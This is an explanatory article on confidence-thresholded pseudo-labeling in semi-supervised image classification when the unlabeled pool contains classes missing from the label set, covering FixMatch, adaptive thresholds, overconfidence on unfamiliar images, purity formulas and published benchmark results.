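# Confidence-thresholded pseudo-labeling when unlabeled data contains unseen classes

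## What does a confidence threshold do, and what are unseen classes?

Confidence-thresholded pseudo-labeling is a way to train a classifier (a program that sorts inputs such as photographs into a fixed list of classes) when people have labeled only a small part of the data. The classifier predicts a class for each unlabeled example, and training uses the confident predictions, called pseudo-labels, as if a person had supplied them. The confidence threshold, τ, is the minimum probability a prediction needs before training uses it. The method does very well on standard image benchmarks, where every unlabeled image belongs to one of the labeled classes. But when a large set of images is collected from elsewhere and nobody checks it, some images show things from unseen classes, which are classes missing from the list. Any pseudo-label for such an image is wrong because the classifier can only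 choose from the list.

Pseudo-labeling is a form of semi-supervised learning, which combines a small labeled set with a large unlabeled one. *A Survey on Deep Semi-supervised Learning* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to the 1970s and says that its aim in classification is to beat the labels-only baseline, a classifier trained on the labeled examples alone. Most methods minimize a sum of two main terms, an ordinary loss on the labeled examples and a weighted loss on the unlabeled ones, and they differ mainly in the second. All of them rely on assumptions about the data, and pseudo-labeling assumes that confident predictions are mostly correct. Yang and colleagues consider this plausible when the classes form well-separated clusters, but warn that unlabeled data can lower accuracy when a method's assumptions fail. Pseudo-labeling's assumption always fails for images from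 unseen classes, because any label the classifier gives them is wrong, however confident the prediction.

The probabilities come from a function called softmax. A neural network with K classes ends in K raw scores z₁ to z_K, and softmax turns them into

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

so that all K numbers are positive and add up to 1. Take a classifier for six animals: bird, cat, deer, dog, frog and horse. If a photograph gets a raw score of 6 for horse, 2 for deer, 1 for dog and 0 for the rest, softmax gives horse 0.97 and deer 0.02, and the other four share what remains. The largest of these numbers is the classifier's confidence. There is no seventh entry for "none of these", so the six add up to 1 for a photograph of a truck as well. A classifier of this kind, which must put every input into one of the K labeled classes, is a closed-set classifier.

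### FixMatch, step by step

Most work on unseen classes starts from FixMatch (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020), an algorithm that combines two older ideas, thresholded pseudo-labeling and consistency regularization. Consistency regularization trains a model to give the same answer for differently altered versions of the same image.

1. FixMatch makes a weakly altered copy: it flips the image left to right half the time and shifts it by up to 12.5% in each direction. The classifier gives this copy 0.97 for horse.
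2. It compares 0.97 with τ, usually 0.95. The prediction passes, so "horse" becomes the pseudo-label, with the full probability of 1 on horse and 0 elsewhere. At 0.90 the image would have contributed nothing this time round, though it could still pass later in training.
3. It makes a strongly altered copy, with random changes to things like color, contrast and angle, and with a patch of the image blanked out. On this copy the classifier gives horse only 0.60.
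4. The loss is the cross-entropy between the pseudo-label and the second prediction, which here is −ln 0.60, or about 0.51. The update to the network raises the probability of horse on the distorted copy.

For a whole batch the unlabeled loss is

$$\ell_u = \frac{1}{\mu B}\sum_{b=1}^{\mu B} \mathbb{1}\big(\max(q_b)\ge\tau\big)\; \mathrm{H}\big(\hat{q}_b,\; p_m(y \mid \mathcal{A}(u_b))\big)$$

Here B is the number of labeled images in the batch and μB is the number of unlabeled ones. The vector q_b holds the probabilities for the weak copy of image u_b, and q̂_b is the pseudo-label. 𝒜(u_b) is the strong copy, p_m is the classifier's prediction for it, and H is the cross-entropy. The indicator 𝟙 equals 1 if the top probability reaches τ and 0 otherwise. FixMatch minimizes ℓ_s + λ_u ℓ_u, where ℓ_s is the usual cross-entropy on weakly altered labeled images and λ_u is a weight.

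Sohn and colleagues used B = 64, μ = 7 and λ_u = 1 on the smaller benchmarks, so each step covers 448 unlabeled images. The unlabeled term is a sum divided by 448, however many images pass the threshold. It is small early on, when few predictions reach τ, and grows as the classifier becomes more confident. The value 0.95 is only a convention. On ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, they set τ to 0.7 and λ_u to 10.

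FixMatch depends heavily on pairing a weakly altered copy of each image with a strongly altered one. When the researchers replaced the strong copy with another weak one, accuracy peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%. Their main comparison also supports this. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small color photographs in ten classes, FixMatch had an error rate of 5.07% with 250 labels, compared with 49.78% for older pseudo-labeling in the same codebase and 41.92% for a labels-only baseline with the same strong alterations.

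What the threshold itself contributes is a narrower matter. Sohn and colleagues varied τ on one 250-label split of CIFAR-10 and recorded, at the end of training, how many unlabeled images passed and how many of those had a wrong pseudo-label:

| τ | Unlabeled images that pass (%) | Wrong pseudo-labels among them (%) | Test error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100.00 | 6.39 | 6.40 |
| 0.75 | 99.82 | 5.35 | 5.09 |
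| 0.95 | 98.13 | 3.47 | 4.84 |
| 0.99 | 92.14 | 2.06 | 5.05 |

A higher threshold accepts somewhat fewer pseudo-labels but improves their purity, the fraction that are correct. At 0.95, purity is about 96.5%. The drop in test error from 6.40% to about 5% looks real, but a single split gives no good reason to prefer 0.95 to 0.99. The second column matters most for unseen classes because it shows that, by the end of training, a threshold of 0.95 excludes fewer than two images in a hundred. That did no harm here because every image in the pool belonged to one of the ten classes.

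### Classes that have no labels

*Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Oliver, Odena and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which the unlabeled pool almost certainly contains none of the labeled classes. Somebody wants a classifier that tells ten people's faces apart but has only a few photographs of each, so they add a large collection of photographs of random people. If the classifier is confident about one of these photographs, FixMatch labels the stranger as one of the ten and trains on that label.

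The general problem is open-set semi-supervised learning. Fan, Kukleva and colleagues (2023), in *SSB*, define it with three sets of classes that do not overlap:

- the labeled classes, which are the ten people. An example from one of these is an inlier, whether or not it has a label itself;
- the classes present only in the unlabeled pool, which are the strangers in the added photographs. Their examples are training outliers;
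- the classes that turn up only at test time, such as a visitor who walks past the camera after training has finished. Their examples are new outliers.

The unlabeled pool mixes inliers with training outliers, and the outlier share, π, is the fraction of the pool made up of outliers. In the face example, π is close to 1. The usual goal is to classify inliers correctly and reject outliers of both kinds. The literature uses "seen" inconsistently. *IOMatch* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2023) uses it for the labeled classes, while Fan and colleagues use "seen outliers" for training outliers, which have no labels.

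Researchers normally build test cases by hiding classes from an existing dataset. The most common test labels some images from the six animal classes of CIFAR-10 and leaves the four vehicle classes in the pool without labels, so π is about 0.4. For new outliers, researchers add images from other datasets, such as photographs of house numbers. CIFAR-100, with a hundred classes, allows harsher tests. In one setting, Li and colleagues label images from only 20 of the classes, so π is about 0.8. These pools are tidier than a real one would be, with classes of equal size and a known outlier share. *Hub for Outliers, Spokes for Inliers* (2026), which proposes a rival method, argues that a run of open-set methods from 2021 to 2025 assume balanced classes and do poorly when the unlabeled data is unbalanced.

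In the vehicle case, a truck goes through the same four steps as the horse. If the model assigns its weak copy a probability of 0.96 for horse, the truck passes the threshold, and the loss treats it like a real horse image, so training raises the probability of horse on the distorted copy of the truck.

Unseen classes in the unlabeled data need not ruin the classifier. Sohn and colleagues tested FixMatch on STL-10, whose 100,000 unlabeled images include some from outside the distribution of the labeled ones. With 1,000 labels, FixMatch had an error of 5.17%, against 19.86% for a baseline trained only on the labeled images. But Oliver and colleagues found that performance can fall drastically when the labeled and unlabeled data contain different classes.

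The damage can build up through confirmation bias, which Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, define as a network's overfitting to its own incorrect pseudo-labels. A wrong prediction becomes a training target, and training on it makes the network more confident in the mistake and harder to correct. In their experiments on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, plain pseudo-labeling without a threshold had a validation error of 11.40%. Mixup, which reduces confidence by training on blends of two images and of their labels, lowered the error to 7.16%. With 500 labels, mixup was not enough and the error was 32.10%, partly because pseudo-labels make up nearly all of the loss when there are few labeled examples. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) also finds the bias more severe with fewer labels.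 These results concern inliers, for which a correct label exists. If the network mistakes a horse for a deer, training on labeled horses still counteracts the error, but there are no labeled trucks to correct a mistake about a truck. Saito, Kim and Saenko (2021) make a similar point in *OpenMatch*, noting that outliers have no labeled neighbors. Without some extra mechanism, a truck that has passed the threshold stops doing harm only if the network's confidence in its prediction later falls below τ. Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand (2026), in *Semi-Supervised Hierarchical Open-Set Classification*, include a component specifically to limit overconfidence in pseudo-labels from a mixed pool.

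### Three neighboring problems

Out-of-distribution detection, or novelty detection, also involves recognizing inputs from unfamiliar classes, but it usually starts with plenty of labeled inliers and involves no self-training. An error there produces one wrong answer at test time, whereas an error during open-set semi-supervised training becomes a target that changes the classifier.

Open-world semi-supervised learning uses the same kind of unlabeled pool but has a more ambitious goal. As *SECOS* (2026) describes it, the algorithm must discover the new classes by sorting the novel examples into meaningful groups, while an open-set method may simply reject them.

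In open-set domain adaptation, the unlabeled data contains new classes and also follows a different distribution from the labeled data. For instance, the labeled images may be photographs and the unlabeled ones drawings. Saito and colleagues add that work on this problem generally starts from a network pretrained on ImageNet, whose features already help to separate outliers, while they train their own networks from scratch.

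### Measuring success

The goal has two parts, so one number cannot measure both. The most common measure is closed-set accuracy, the percentage of correct answers on test examples from the labeled classes only. It shows whether the unlabeled pool helped with the original task, provided that the labels-only baseline is a good one. When Oliver and colleagues gave the baseline and each semi-supervised method 1,000 tuning trials, the semi-supervised methods' advantage shrank. An earlier paper had reported that one method cut the error on CIFAR-10 from 34.85% to 12.36%, but Oliver and colleagues found that it cut the error from 20.26% to 16.37%. Results also depend on when training stops. Li and colleagues report each method's best result over all epochs (passes through the training data), which treats the methods alike but probably overstates how well they all perform, since a user has no test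 labels for choosing the best epoch.

Closed-set accuracy excludes outliers, so many papers report AUROC for them. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a random outlier a higher outlier score than it gives a random inlier. If three inliers score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and two outliers score 0.5 and 0.9, the outlier scores higher in five of the six outlier-inlier pairs, so AUROC is 5/6, or 83%. Random scores would give 50% on average. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so a detector with a high AUROC can still reject far too much or too little at a given cutoff. Figures from different papers may also cover different outliers. Fan and colleagues average over training outliers and new outliers, whereas Saito and colleagues report the two separately.

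Balanced accuracy does take the cutoff into account. It treats all outliers as one extra class and averages the recall, the share of a class's examples that get the right answer, over all K+1 classes:

$$\mathrm{BA} = \frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=1}^{K+1}\mathrm{Recall}_k$$

Suppose the six-animal classifier names 90% of the animals in each class correctly, which makes its closed-set accuracy 90%. If a detector then rejects every image, recall is 0 for each animal and 1 for outliers, so balanced accuracy is 1/7, or about 14%. Closed-set accuracy stays at 90% because it is computed without the detector. A detector that rejects nothing is just as useless, but its balanced accuracy is 6 × 0.9 / 7, or about 77%, and would be 88% with 50 labeled classes. A low balanced accuracy is therefore a clear warning, but when K is large, a high one is little evidence that the detector rejects outliers.

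Li and colleagues tested OpenMatch, which filters the unlabeled pool with an outlier detector, on CIFAR-10. With 25 labels per class, its closed-set accuracy was 66.27% and its balanced accuracy was 20.35%. With 4 labels per class, its balanced accuracy was 14.37%, almost exactly the score for calling everything an outlier. Li and colleagues attribute the low scores to outlier detectors, which tend to reject most of the inliers when labels are this scarce.

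Closed-set accuracy and AUROC can also move in opposite directions. Fan and colleagues trained a classifier and an outlier detector on shared features, then added confident pseudo-labels to the classifier's training without checking whether the images were inliers. Closed-set accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 78.05% to 90.28%, while AUROC fell from 89.67% to 63.46%. They attribute the fall to the classifier pulling a truck pseudo-labeled "horse" towards real horses in the shared features, when the detector has to separate the two. The model trained with these pseudo-labels would be better for sorting only animals, but the one trained without them might well be better if trucks also appear at test time.

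## Why do unseen classes pass the threshold?

An image from an unseen class can pass the threshold because softmax compares the known classes only with one another. Suppose a classifier knows only horse, deer and dog, and its raw scores for an image are 6, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are about 403.4, 2.7 and 1, so horse gets 403.4/407.1, or 0.99. Softmax uses only these scores, so any image that produces them gets 0.99 for horse, whether it shows a horse, a truck or random static. Only the differences between the scores matter. Scores of −94, −99 and −100 also give 0.99, because subtracting 100 from each score divides every exponential by the same number. A network can therefore be confident that an image shows a horse when there is very little evidence for any of the three animals, provided there is even less for deer and dog.

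An image passes the threshold when its top score is far enough ahead of the others. In the six-animal classifier, if the other five scores are equal, a lead of ln 95, or about 4.6, gives a top probability of 0.95. An image of a truck can therefore pass without looking much like a horse, as long as its score for horse is well above its scores for the other five animals.

### Confidence on unfamiliar images

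This shows that a classifier could be confident about a truck, but not that real networks are. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a very common kind of network must be confident about some unfamiliar inputs. A ReLU is a unit that outputs its input when that is positive and 0 otherwise. A network of such units splits the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every raw score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Now take an input x and multiply all its values by a growing number α. Beyond some point the scaled input stays in one region, and there the lead of class k over class j is

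$$f_k(\alpha x) - f_j(\alpha x) = \alpha\,\langle v_k - v_j,\, x\rangle + (a_k - a_j)$$

where v_k holds the linear weights for class k in that region and a_k is the constant. For the class with the largest ⟨v_k, x⟩, the lead over every other class grows without limit as α grows, so its softmax probability approaches 1. The result holds for almost every starting input x, on the condition that no two classes have identical weights in any region. Hein and colleagues think a normally trained network would hardly ever break this condition.

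Real images can't be scaled up without limit, because a pixel has a maximum brightness, and Hein and colleagues accept that the theorem does not directly apply to them. They therefore tried the construction on actual classifiers. They scaled up random noise until a CIFAR-10 classifier was 99.9% confident, which took a median factor of 8.1, and then forced the pixels back into the permitted range. The classifier was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the resulting images, so nearly all of them would have passed FixMatch's usual threshold, although they don't resemble the photographs in a real unlabeled set.

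The same classifier's average confidence was 0.949 on CIFAR-10 test images, 0.764 on CIFAR-100 images, 0.800 on photographs of house numbers and 0.825 on plain noise. Unfamiliar images get lower confidence on average, so a threshold can filter out some of them, but the overlap is large. A cutoff that kept 95% of the CIFAR-10 images also kept 71.5% of the CIFAR-100 images. The classifier had learned from the full set of CIFAR-10 labels, far more than pseudo-labeling experiments usually have.

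Distance from the training data probably isn't the main reason the network is confident on CIFAR-100. Hein and colleagues also trained a network to spread its probabilities evenly over the ten classes on noise images and slightly altered versions of them. Average confidence fell to 0.100 on noise, the lowest possible value with ten classes, and to 0.263 on house numbers, but stayed at 0.764 on CIFAR-100. They observe that confidence is harder to reduce when the unfamiliar images are structured like the training images. A photograph of a truck in a field shares edges, textures and a background with photographs of horses, and the network's scores for the animals depend on such features.

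Some methods prevent high confidence far from the training data. Hein and colleagues prove that radial basis function networks, whose scores fade with distance from the training examples, give nearly equal probabilities to all classes far away. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding a suitable extra class also keeps confidence from becoming arbitrarily high there. Neither guarantee covers an image from an unseen class, such as a truck, that the network places close to the horses.

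### Why calibration does not help

Calibrating the classifier on labeled images does not ensure that its confidence matches its accuracy on the unlabeled pool. A classifier is calibrated on a set of images if, for instance, 95% of the predictions it makes with 95% confidence on that set are correct. The labeled set contains only inliers, so calibration measured on it does not show how many outliers reach 0.95. Suppose the classifier is perfectly calibrated on animals, and a third of the images in the pool with confidence near 0.95 are trucks. Then the accuracy of those predictions is 0.95 × 2/3, or 63%.

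The most common adjustment, temperature scaling, divides all the raw scores by a constant T. With T = 2, the scores 6, 1 and 0 become 3, 0.5 and 0, and the top probability falls from 0.99 to 0.88. A truck with these scores would now fail the threshold, but so would a horse with the same scores. A reject option withholds a classifier's prediction when its confidence is low, and a confidence threshold does this for training data. Hein and colleagues argue that neither temperature scaling nor a reject option can identify the far-away inputs in their theorem.

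### How outliers lower purity

The damage to the pseudo-labels depends on how many outliers pass and how many there are to begin with. Let r_in be the fraction of inliers above τ, r_out the fraction of outliers above τ, and a the accuracy of the pseudo-labels on the accepted inliers. In a pool of N images, (1−π)·r_in·N inliers pass, and a fraction a of these have the right label. Another π·r_out·N outliers pass, and none of them has the right label. N cancels, which leaves

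$$\text{purity} = \frac{(1-\pi)\, r_{\text{in}}\, a}{(1-\pi)\, r_{\text{in}} + \pi\, r_{\text{out}}}$$

The table applies this to 10,000 images, using illustrative inputs rather than experimental results. At the lower threshold, r_in = 0.9, a = 0.97 and r_out = 0.3. At the higher one, r_in = 0.6, a = 0.99 and r_out = 0.1.

| Threshold | π | Inliers accepted | Outliers accepted | Correct pseudo-labels | Purity |
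|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 0 | 9,000 | 0 | 8,730 | 97% |
| Lower | 0.4 | 5,400 | 1,200 | 5,238 | 79% |
| Lower | 0.8 | 1,800 | 2,400 | 1,746 | 42% |
| Higher | 0 | 6,000 | 0 | 5,940 | 99% |
| Higher | 0.4 | 3,600 | 400 | 3,564 | 89% |
| Higher | 0.8 | 1,200 | 800 | 1,188 | 59% |

The pass rates and the accuracy on inliers are the same in the first three rows, so purity falls from 97% to 42% only because the pool contains more outliers. Raising τ helps, but at π = 0.4 it removes 1,800 inliers along with 800 outliers, and those inliers are the hardest for the classifier. At π = 0.8, two in five of the remaining pseudo-labels are still wrong.

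Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by (1−π)·r_in gives a more convenient version:

$$\text{purity} = \frac{a}{1 + \dfrac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\dfrac{r_{\text{out}}}{r_{\text{in}}}}$$

Apart from a, the threshold affects purity only through the ratio of the outlier pass rate to the inlier pass rate. To reach 90% purity at π = 0.8 with a = 0.99, that ratio has to be 0.025, so inliers must pass 40 times as often as outliers. For the CIFAR-10 classifier that Hein and colleagues tested, the ratio was 0.715/0.95, or about 0.75, at the cutoff that kept 95% of inliers. With π = 0.4, purity could not have exceeded 67% even if every accepted inlier had the right label. A stricter cutoff would presumably have given a lower ratio, but by this measure the illustrative r_out of 0.3 is rather optimistic.

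Accuracy may fall only slightly even when purity is low. *CaliMatch* (2025), which calibrates the classifier and an outlier detector together, bounds the difference between FixMatch's gradient (the direction of its update to the network) and the gradient from correct labels. The bound is proportional to the fraction of wrong pseudo-labels, but it is an upper limit, and the actual harm may be much smaller. For example, a truck labeled "horse" may sit in a part of the feature space that contains no animals, where it has little effect on the boundary between horses and deer. *Exploration and Exploitation of Unlabeled Data for Open-Set Semi-Supervised Learning* (2023) found only small gaps between FixMatch with and without outliers on two datasets, and a gap of about 10% on a third.

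### The feedback loop

The pass rates in the formula also change during training. When FixMatch accepts a truck as a horse, it trains the network on a strongly altered copy of the truck with "horse" as the target. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the raw score of class j is p_j − 1 if j is the pseudo-label and p_j otherwise. If the network gives the altered copy a horse probability of 0.60, the derivative for horse is −0.40, so the update raises the horse score and lowers each other score in proportion to its probability.

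The network can only make this change by adjusting weights that it also uses for other images, so its predictions for trucks with similar wheels, cabs and backgrounds are likely to move towards "horse" as well. A truck whose probability of "horse" was 0.93 may now reach 0.95 and become a training example itself, which raises the probability for similar images in turn. r_out can therefore rise while τ stays fixed. If r_out doubled from 0.3 to 0.6 in the lower-threshold example with π = 0.4, purity would drop from 79% to 67%. The push towards "horse" weakens only as the predicted probability approaches 1.

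Liu, Ma and colleagues (2022) observed something like this in *Open-Set Semi-Supervised Object Detection*, where the model has to draw a box around each object in an image and name it. In the method they studied, a teacher network produces pseudo-labels for a student network, and a moving average of the student's weights updates the teacher. As training went on, the model mistook a growing share of unseen-class objects for known ones. Liu and colleagues call this semantic expansion, meaning that the region the model assigns to a known class grows to cover unfamiliar objects. They also found that pseudo-labeling made the top softmax probability a worse signal for detecting outliers, which they tentatively blame on noise in the pseudo-labels. The rising share fits the feedback loop, but it does not prove that accepted outliers caused the rise, because a model that became more confident about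 everything would show the same trend.

Saito and colleagues came closer to testing this by adding the same kind of outlier detector to a FixMatch model and a labels-only model, then comparing how well each separated inliers from outliers. On CIFAR-10 with 100 labels per class, AUROC was 64.7% for the labels-only model and 60.4% for FixMatch. On CIFAR-100 with 80 known classes, it was 73.9% for the labels-only model and 66.1% for FixMatch. FixMatch also did worse on new outliers, where the CIFAR-10 labels-only model averaged 80.8% across several test sets and FixMatch averaged 73.9%. They conclude that FixMatch confuses inliers with outliers and gives pseudo-labels to both.

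The result was the opposite on ImageNet-30, a set of larger photographs in 30 classes, where FixMatch raised AUROC from 80.3% to 88.6%. Saito and colleagues suggest that outliers are easier to detect there, so mostly inliers pass the threshold. The loop would then improve detection, since training on inliers raises the model's confidence on them more than on outliers. This is plausible but can't be the whole explanation, because the labels-only AUROC on CIFAR-100 with 55 known classes was almost the same, at 79.9%, and FixMatch lowered it to 75.8%.

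### Why the errors are systematic

Wrong labels are not always so harmful. Suppose someone labeled each truck as one of six animals by rolling a die. The predictions with the lowest average loss would give each animal a probability of 1/6. A network that learned these predictions would be too unsure about trucks for any to pass the threshold. A network could fit the random labels only by memorizing the label of each image.

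Pseudo-labels come from the network's own predictions, so trucks that look alike tend to get the same label. The network can then fit those labels with a simple rule, such as treating a certain boxy shape as a sign of a horse. If nine in ten accepted trucks of some type are labeled "horse", the network minimizes its average loss on that type by predicting horse with probability 0.9. The threshold makes the labels agree more, because it discards trucks with low-confidence predictions and keeps those the network most confidently misclassifies.

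Which mistake a model makes depends partly on how closely the unseen objects resemble known ones. In *Semi-Supervised Object Detection with Uncurated Unlabeled Data for Remote Sensing Images*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) give the example of a detector trained to find vehicles in aerial images that also marks ships and harbors. They expect a fixed confidence threshold to fail here because the unfamiliar objects look similar to the known ones, and they add that self-training makes the confusion worse. The mistake also depends partly on chance. In *FlexMatch*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) noticed that early in training a model may put most of the unlabeled images into a single class, and that the class depends on the network's random starting weights.

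### Do adaptive thresholds make it worse?

FlexMatch and several other methods change the threshold during training because a fixed value of 0.95 wastes a lot of unlabeled data early on, particularly in classes that are hard to learn. The best policy is unsettled even without outliers, and *MTSSL* (2026) still describes the effect of τ as ambiguous. When the unlabeled pool contains outliers, a lower threshold is risky because it admits images the classifier is unsure about, and outliers are over-represented among those.

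FlexMatch counts the unlabeled images the model has assigned to each class with confidence above the fixed τ. It divides each count by the largest one and multiplies τ by the result to set that class's threshold. If the model has found 4,000 confident horses but only 2,000 confident frogs, the threshold stays at 0.95 for horse and falls to 0.475 for frog. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues replaced each ratio β with β/(2−β), which would lower the frog threshold to 0.32. At that threshold, a truck with a probability of 0.40 for frog would get a pseudo-label, which it would not get under FixMatch.

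As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, the counts are a reasonable measure of how well the model has learned each class only if the unlabeled pool is balanced. Outliers distort the counts. If many airplanes pass the threshold as birds, the bird count rises and the thresholds for the other animals fall, even though the model has learned those animals just as well as before.

The other problem comes from a warm-up rule. While the number of images that have never passed τ exceeds the largest class count, FlexMatch divides each class's count by that number instead. Thresholds therefore start at zero and rise as the model becomes confident about more of the pool. Suppose that, in the CIFAR-10 pool of animals and vehicles, with about 5,000 images per class, all 30,000 animals had passed the fixed threshold of 0.95 and no vehicle had. The 20,000 vehicles would count as unused, so each animal class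 would have a ratio of 5,000/20,000, or 0.25. That gives a threshold of 0.24, or 0.14 with the curved scaling. The top probability among six classes is always at least 1/6, or 0.17, so at 0.14 every vehicle would get a pseudo-label. This result is calculated from the published formulas, not measured, but it shows that the rule treats outliers that should stay unused like inliers the model has yet to learn.

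*FreeMatch* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) instead uses an overall threshold that starts at 1/K and then follows a running average of the model's confidence on all unlabeled images. It scales this threshold down further for classes that get less of the total probability. Outliers with low confidence lower the average, and so the threshold. If inliers averaged 0.949 and outliers 0.764, as in Hein and colleagues' experiment, the overall threshold would settle near 0.95 with no outliers, 0.87 with π = 0.4 and 0.80 with π = 0.8. The distortion is milder than in the FlexMatch example. Wang and colleagues base the rule on the idea that a well-calibrated model's confidence reflects how much it has learned, which does not hold for images from unseen classes.

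Li and colleagues ran all three methods on pools with outliers, using the same networks, data splits and random seeds. The table gives closed-set accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation over three runs.

| Known / unseen classes | π | Labels per class | FixMatch | FlexMatch | FreeMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 6 / 4 | 0.4 | 4 | 81.58 ± 6.63 | 73.34 ± 4.42 | 79.26 ± 4.11 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 / 4 | 0.4 | 25 | 92.94 ± 0.80 | 86.44 ± 3.72 | 92.27 ± 0.15 |
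| CIFAR-100, 20 / 80 | 0.8 | 4 | 46.27 ± 0.64 | 37.93 ± 4.49 | 45.18 ± 8.36 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 / 80 | 0.8 | 25 | 66.45 ± 0.74 | 62.68 ± 2.02 | 64.62 ± 0.79 |
| CIFAR-100, 50 / 50 | 0.5 | 4 | 48.93 ± 5.05 | 44.10 ± 1.88 | 50.26 ± 1.92 |
| CIFAR-100, 50 / 50 | 0.5 | 25 | 68.77 ± 0.89 | 68.98 ± 0.94 | 68.57 ± 0.27 |
| CIFAR-100, 80 / 20 | 0.2 | 4 | 43.06 ± 1.21 | 43.44 ± 2.40 | 47.34 ± 0.57 |
| CIFAR-100, 80 / 20 | 0.2 | 25 | 64.44 ± 0.51 | 64.34 ± 0.64 | 64.41 ± 0.55 |

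FlexMatch's results fit the prediction fairly well. On CIFAR-100 with 4 labels per class, it trails FixMatch by 8.3 points at π = 0.8 and by 4.8 at π = 0.5, and the two are level at π = 0.2. Without outliers, FlexMatch did better. Zhang and colleagues report an error of 39.94% on the full CIFAR-100 with 4 labels per class, against 46.42% for FixMatch, though they used a larger network. Some of the open-set gaps are uncertain. The 8.2-point gap on CIFAR-10 with 4 labels is not much larger than the standard deviations of the two scores, with only three runs. The gaps on CIFAR-10 with 25 labels and on the 20-class task are harder to attribute to chance.

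The FreeMatch results support the prediction much less. FreeMatch is slightly behind FixMatch at π = 0.4 and π = 0.8, but with 4 labels at π = 0.8 its standard deviation is 8.36 points, so that comparison is almost uninformative. At π = 0.2 with 4 labels, it is ahead by 4.3 points, well outside the spread of the runs. When outliers and labels are both few, the extra inliers admitted by a lower threshold may well help more than the extra outliers hurt.

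These scores also don't establish the cause. The number of known classes changes along with π, and each score comes from the best epoch of a run, which would hide damage that builds up late in training. FlexMatch can also do badly without any outliers. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs in which some digits are much more common than others, Zhang and colleagues report an error of 8.19% with 40 labels, against 3.81% for FixMatch. Uneven class counts may therefore be enough to make its thresholds work poorly, and some of its losses on the open-set tasks could come from mistakes on inliers. Counting the outliers that pass each method's threshold during training would help distinguish the two explanations.

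## How much accuracy do unseen classes cost?

There are two ways to measure the cost, and they can point in opposite directions. One compares a classifier trained with a contaminated pool to a classifier trained with a clean pool, which has the same inliers and no outliers. The other compares it to the labels-only baseline. Suppose closed-set accuracy is 70% with labels alone, 90% with a clean pool and 82% with a contaminated one. The outliers cost 8 points, but the pool still adds 12, so it would be a mistake to throw it away. If A stands for closed-set accuracy, then

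$$A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{labels}} = (A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{cont}}) + (A_{\text{cont}} - A_{\text{labels}})$$

The left side is the gain from a clean pool. The first bracket is the part of that gain lost to outliers, which somebody needs to know when deciding whether to clean the pool. The second is the part that remains, which matters for deciding whether to use the pool at all. If a method gains little from clean data, even a small loss can put it below the labels-only baseline. Some methods are below that baseline even with a clean pool, so outliers are not their main problem.

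### The 2018 experiment

Much of the interest in this question goes back to an experiment by Oliver and colleagues, who trained classifiers on the six animal classes of CIFAR-10 with 400 labels per class. They drew the unlabeled images from four classes and varied the mix of animal and vehicle classes, so the share of unlabeled images from unseen classes ranged from 0% to 100%. They tested several methods that predate FixMatch, including pseudo-labeling with a threshold of 0.95, and ran each setting five times.

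All the methods lost accuracy when the unlabeled classes differed from the labeled ones, and in some cases the error was higher than with no unlabeled data. Oliver and colleagues called this surprising and suggested that paying for more labels may be better than collecting unlabeled images that have little to do with the task.

They also cautioned that they did not retune the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate and the weight of the unlabeled loss) for this experiment. The settings came from ordinary CIFAR-10, where the classes match, and retuning might have narrowed the gap. Pseudo-labeling's advantage was also small to begin with. On ordinary CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, it cut the error only from 20.26% to 17.78%, so a loss of three points would have put it behind the baseline.

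Another limitation of the design is that each vehicle class added to the pool replaces an animal class, so the rising error reflects both the harm from outliers and the loss of useful inliers. The comparison with the labels-only baseline avoids this problem, because a lack of inliers can make a pool useless but can't by itself make it worse than no pool. In their review *Robust Semi-Supervised Learning in Open Environments*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2024) also note reports that mismatched unlabeled data made models perform worse than simple supervised training.

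### FixMatch against labels alone

Saito and colleagues compared FixMatch with a labels-only model on pools with outliers. The table gives error rates on inliers, in percent, with standard deviations over three runs.

| Known / unseen classes | Labels per class | Labels only | FixMatch | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 6 / 4 | 50 | 35.7 ± 1.1 | 43.2 ± 1.2 | +7.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 / 4 | 100 | 30.5 ± 0.7 | 29.8 ± 0.6 | −0.7 |
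| CIFAR-10, 6 / 4 | 400 | 20.0 ± 0.3 | 16.3 ± 0.5 | −3.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 55 / 45 | 50 | 37.0 ± 0.8 | 35.4 ± 0.7 | −1.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 55 / 45 | 100 | 27.3 ± 0.5 | 27.3 ± 0.8 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 80 / 20 | 50 | 43.6 ± 0.5 | 41.2 ± 0.7 | −2.4 |
| CIFAR-100, 80 / 20 | 100 | 34.7 ± 0.4 | 34.1 ± 0.4 | −0.6 |
| ImageNet-30, 20 / 10 | 130 | 20.9 ± 1.0 | 12.9 ± 0.4 | −8.0 |

FixMatch did worse than training on the labeled data alone in one of eight settings. Most of its gains on the CIFAR datasets were small, though the gain with 400 labels per class was clear. On ImageNet-30, it cut errors by more than a third.

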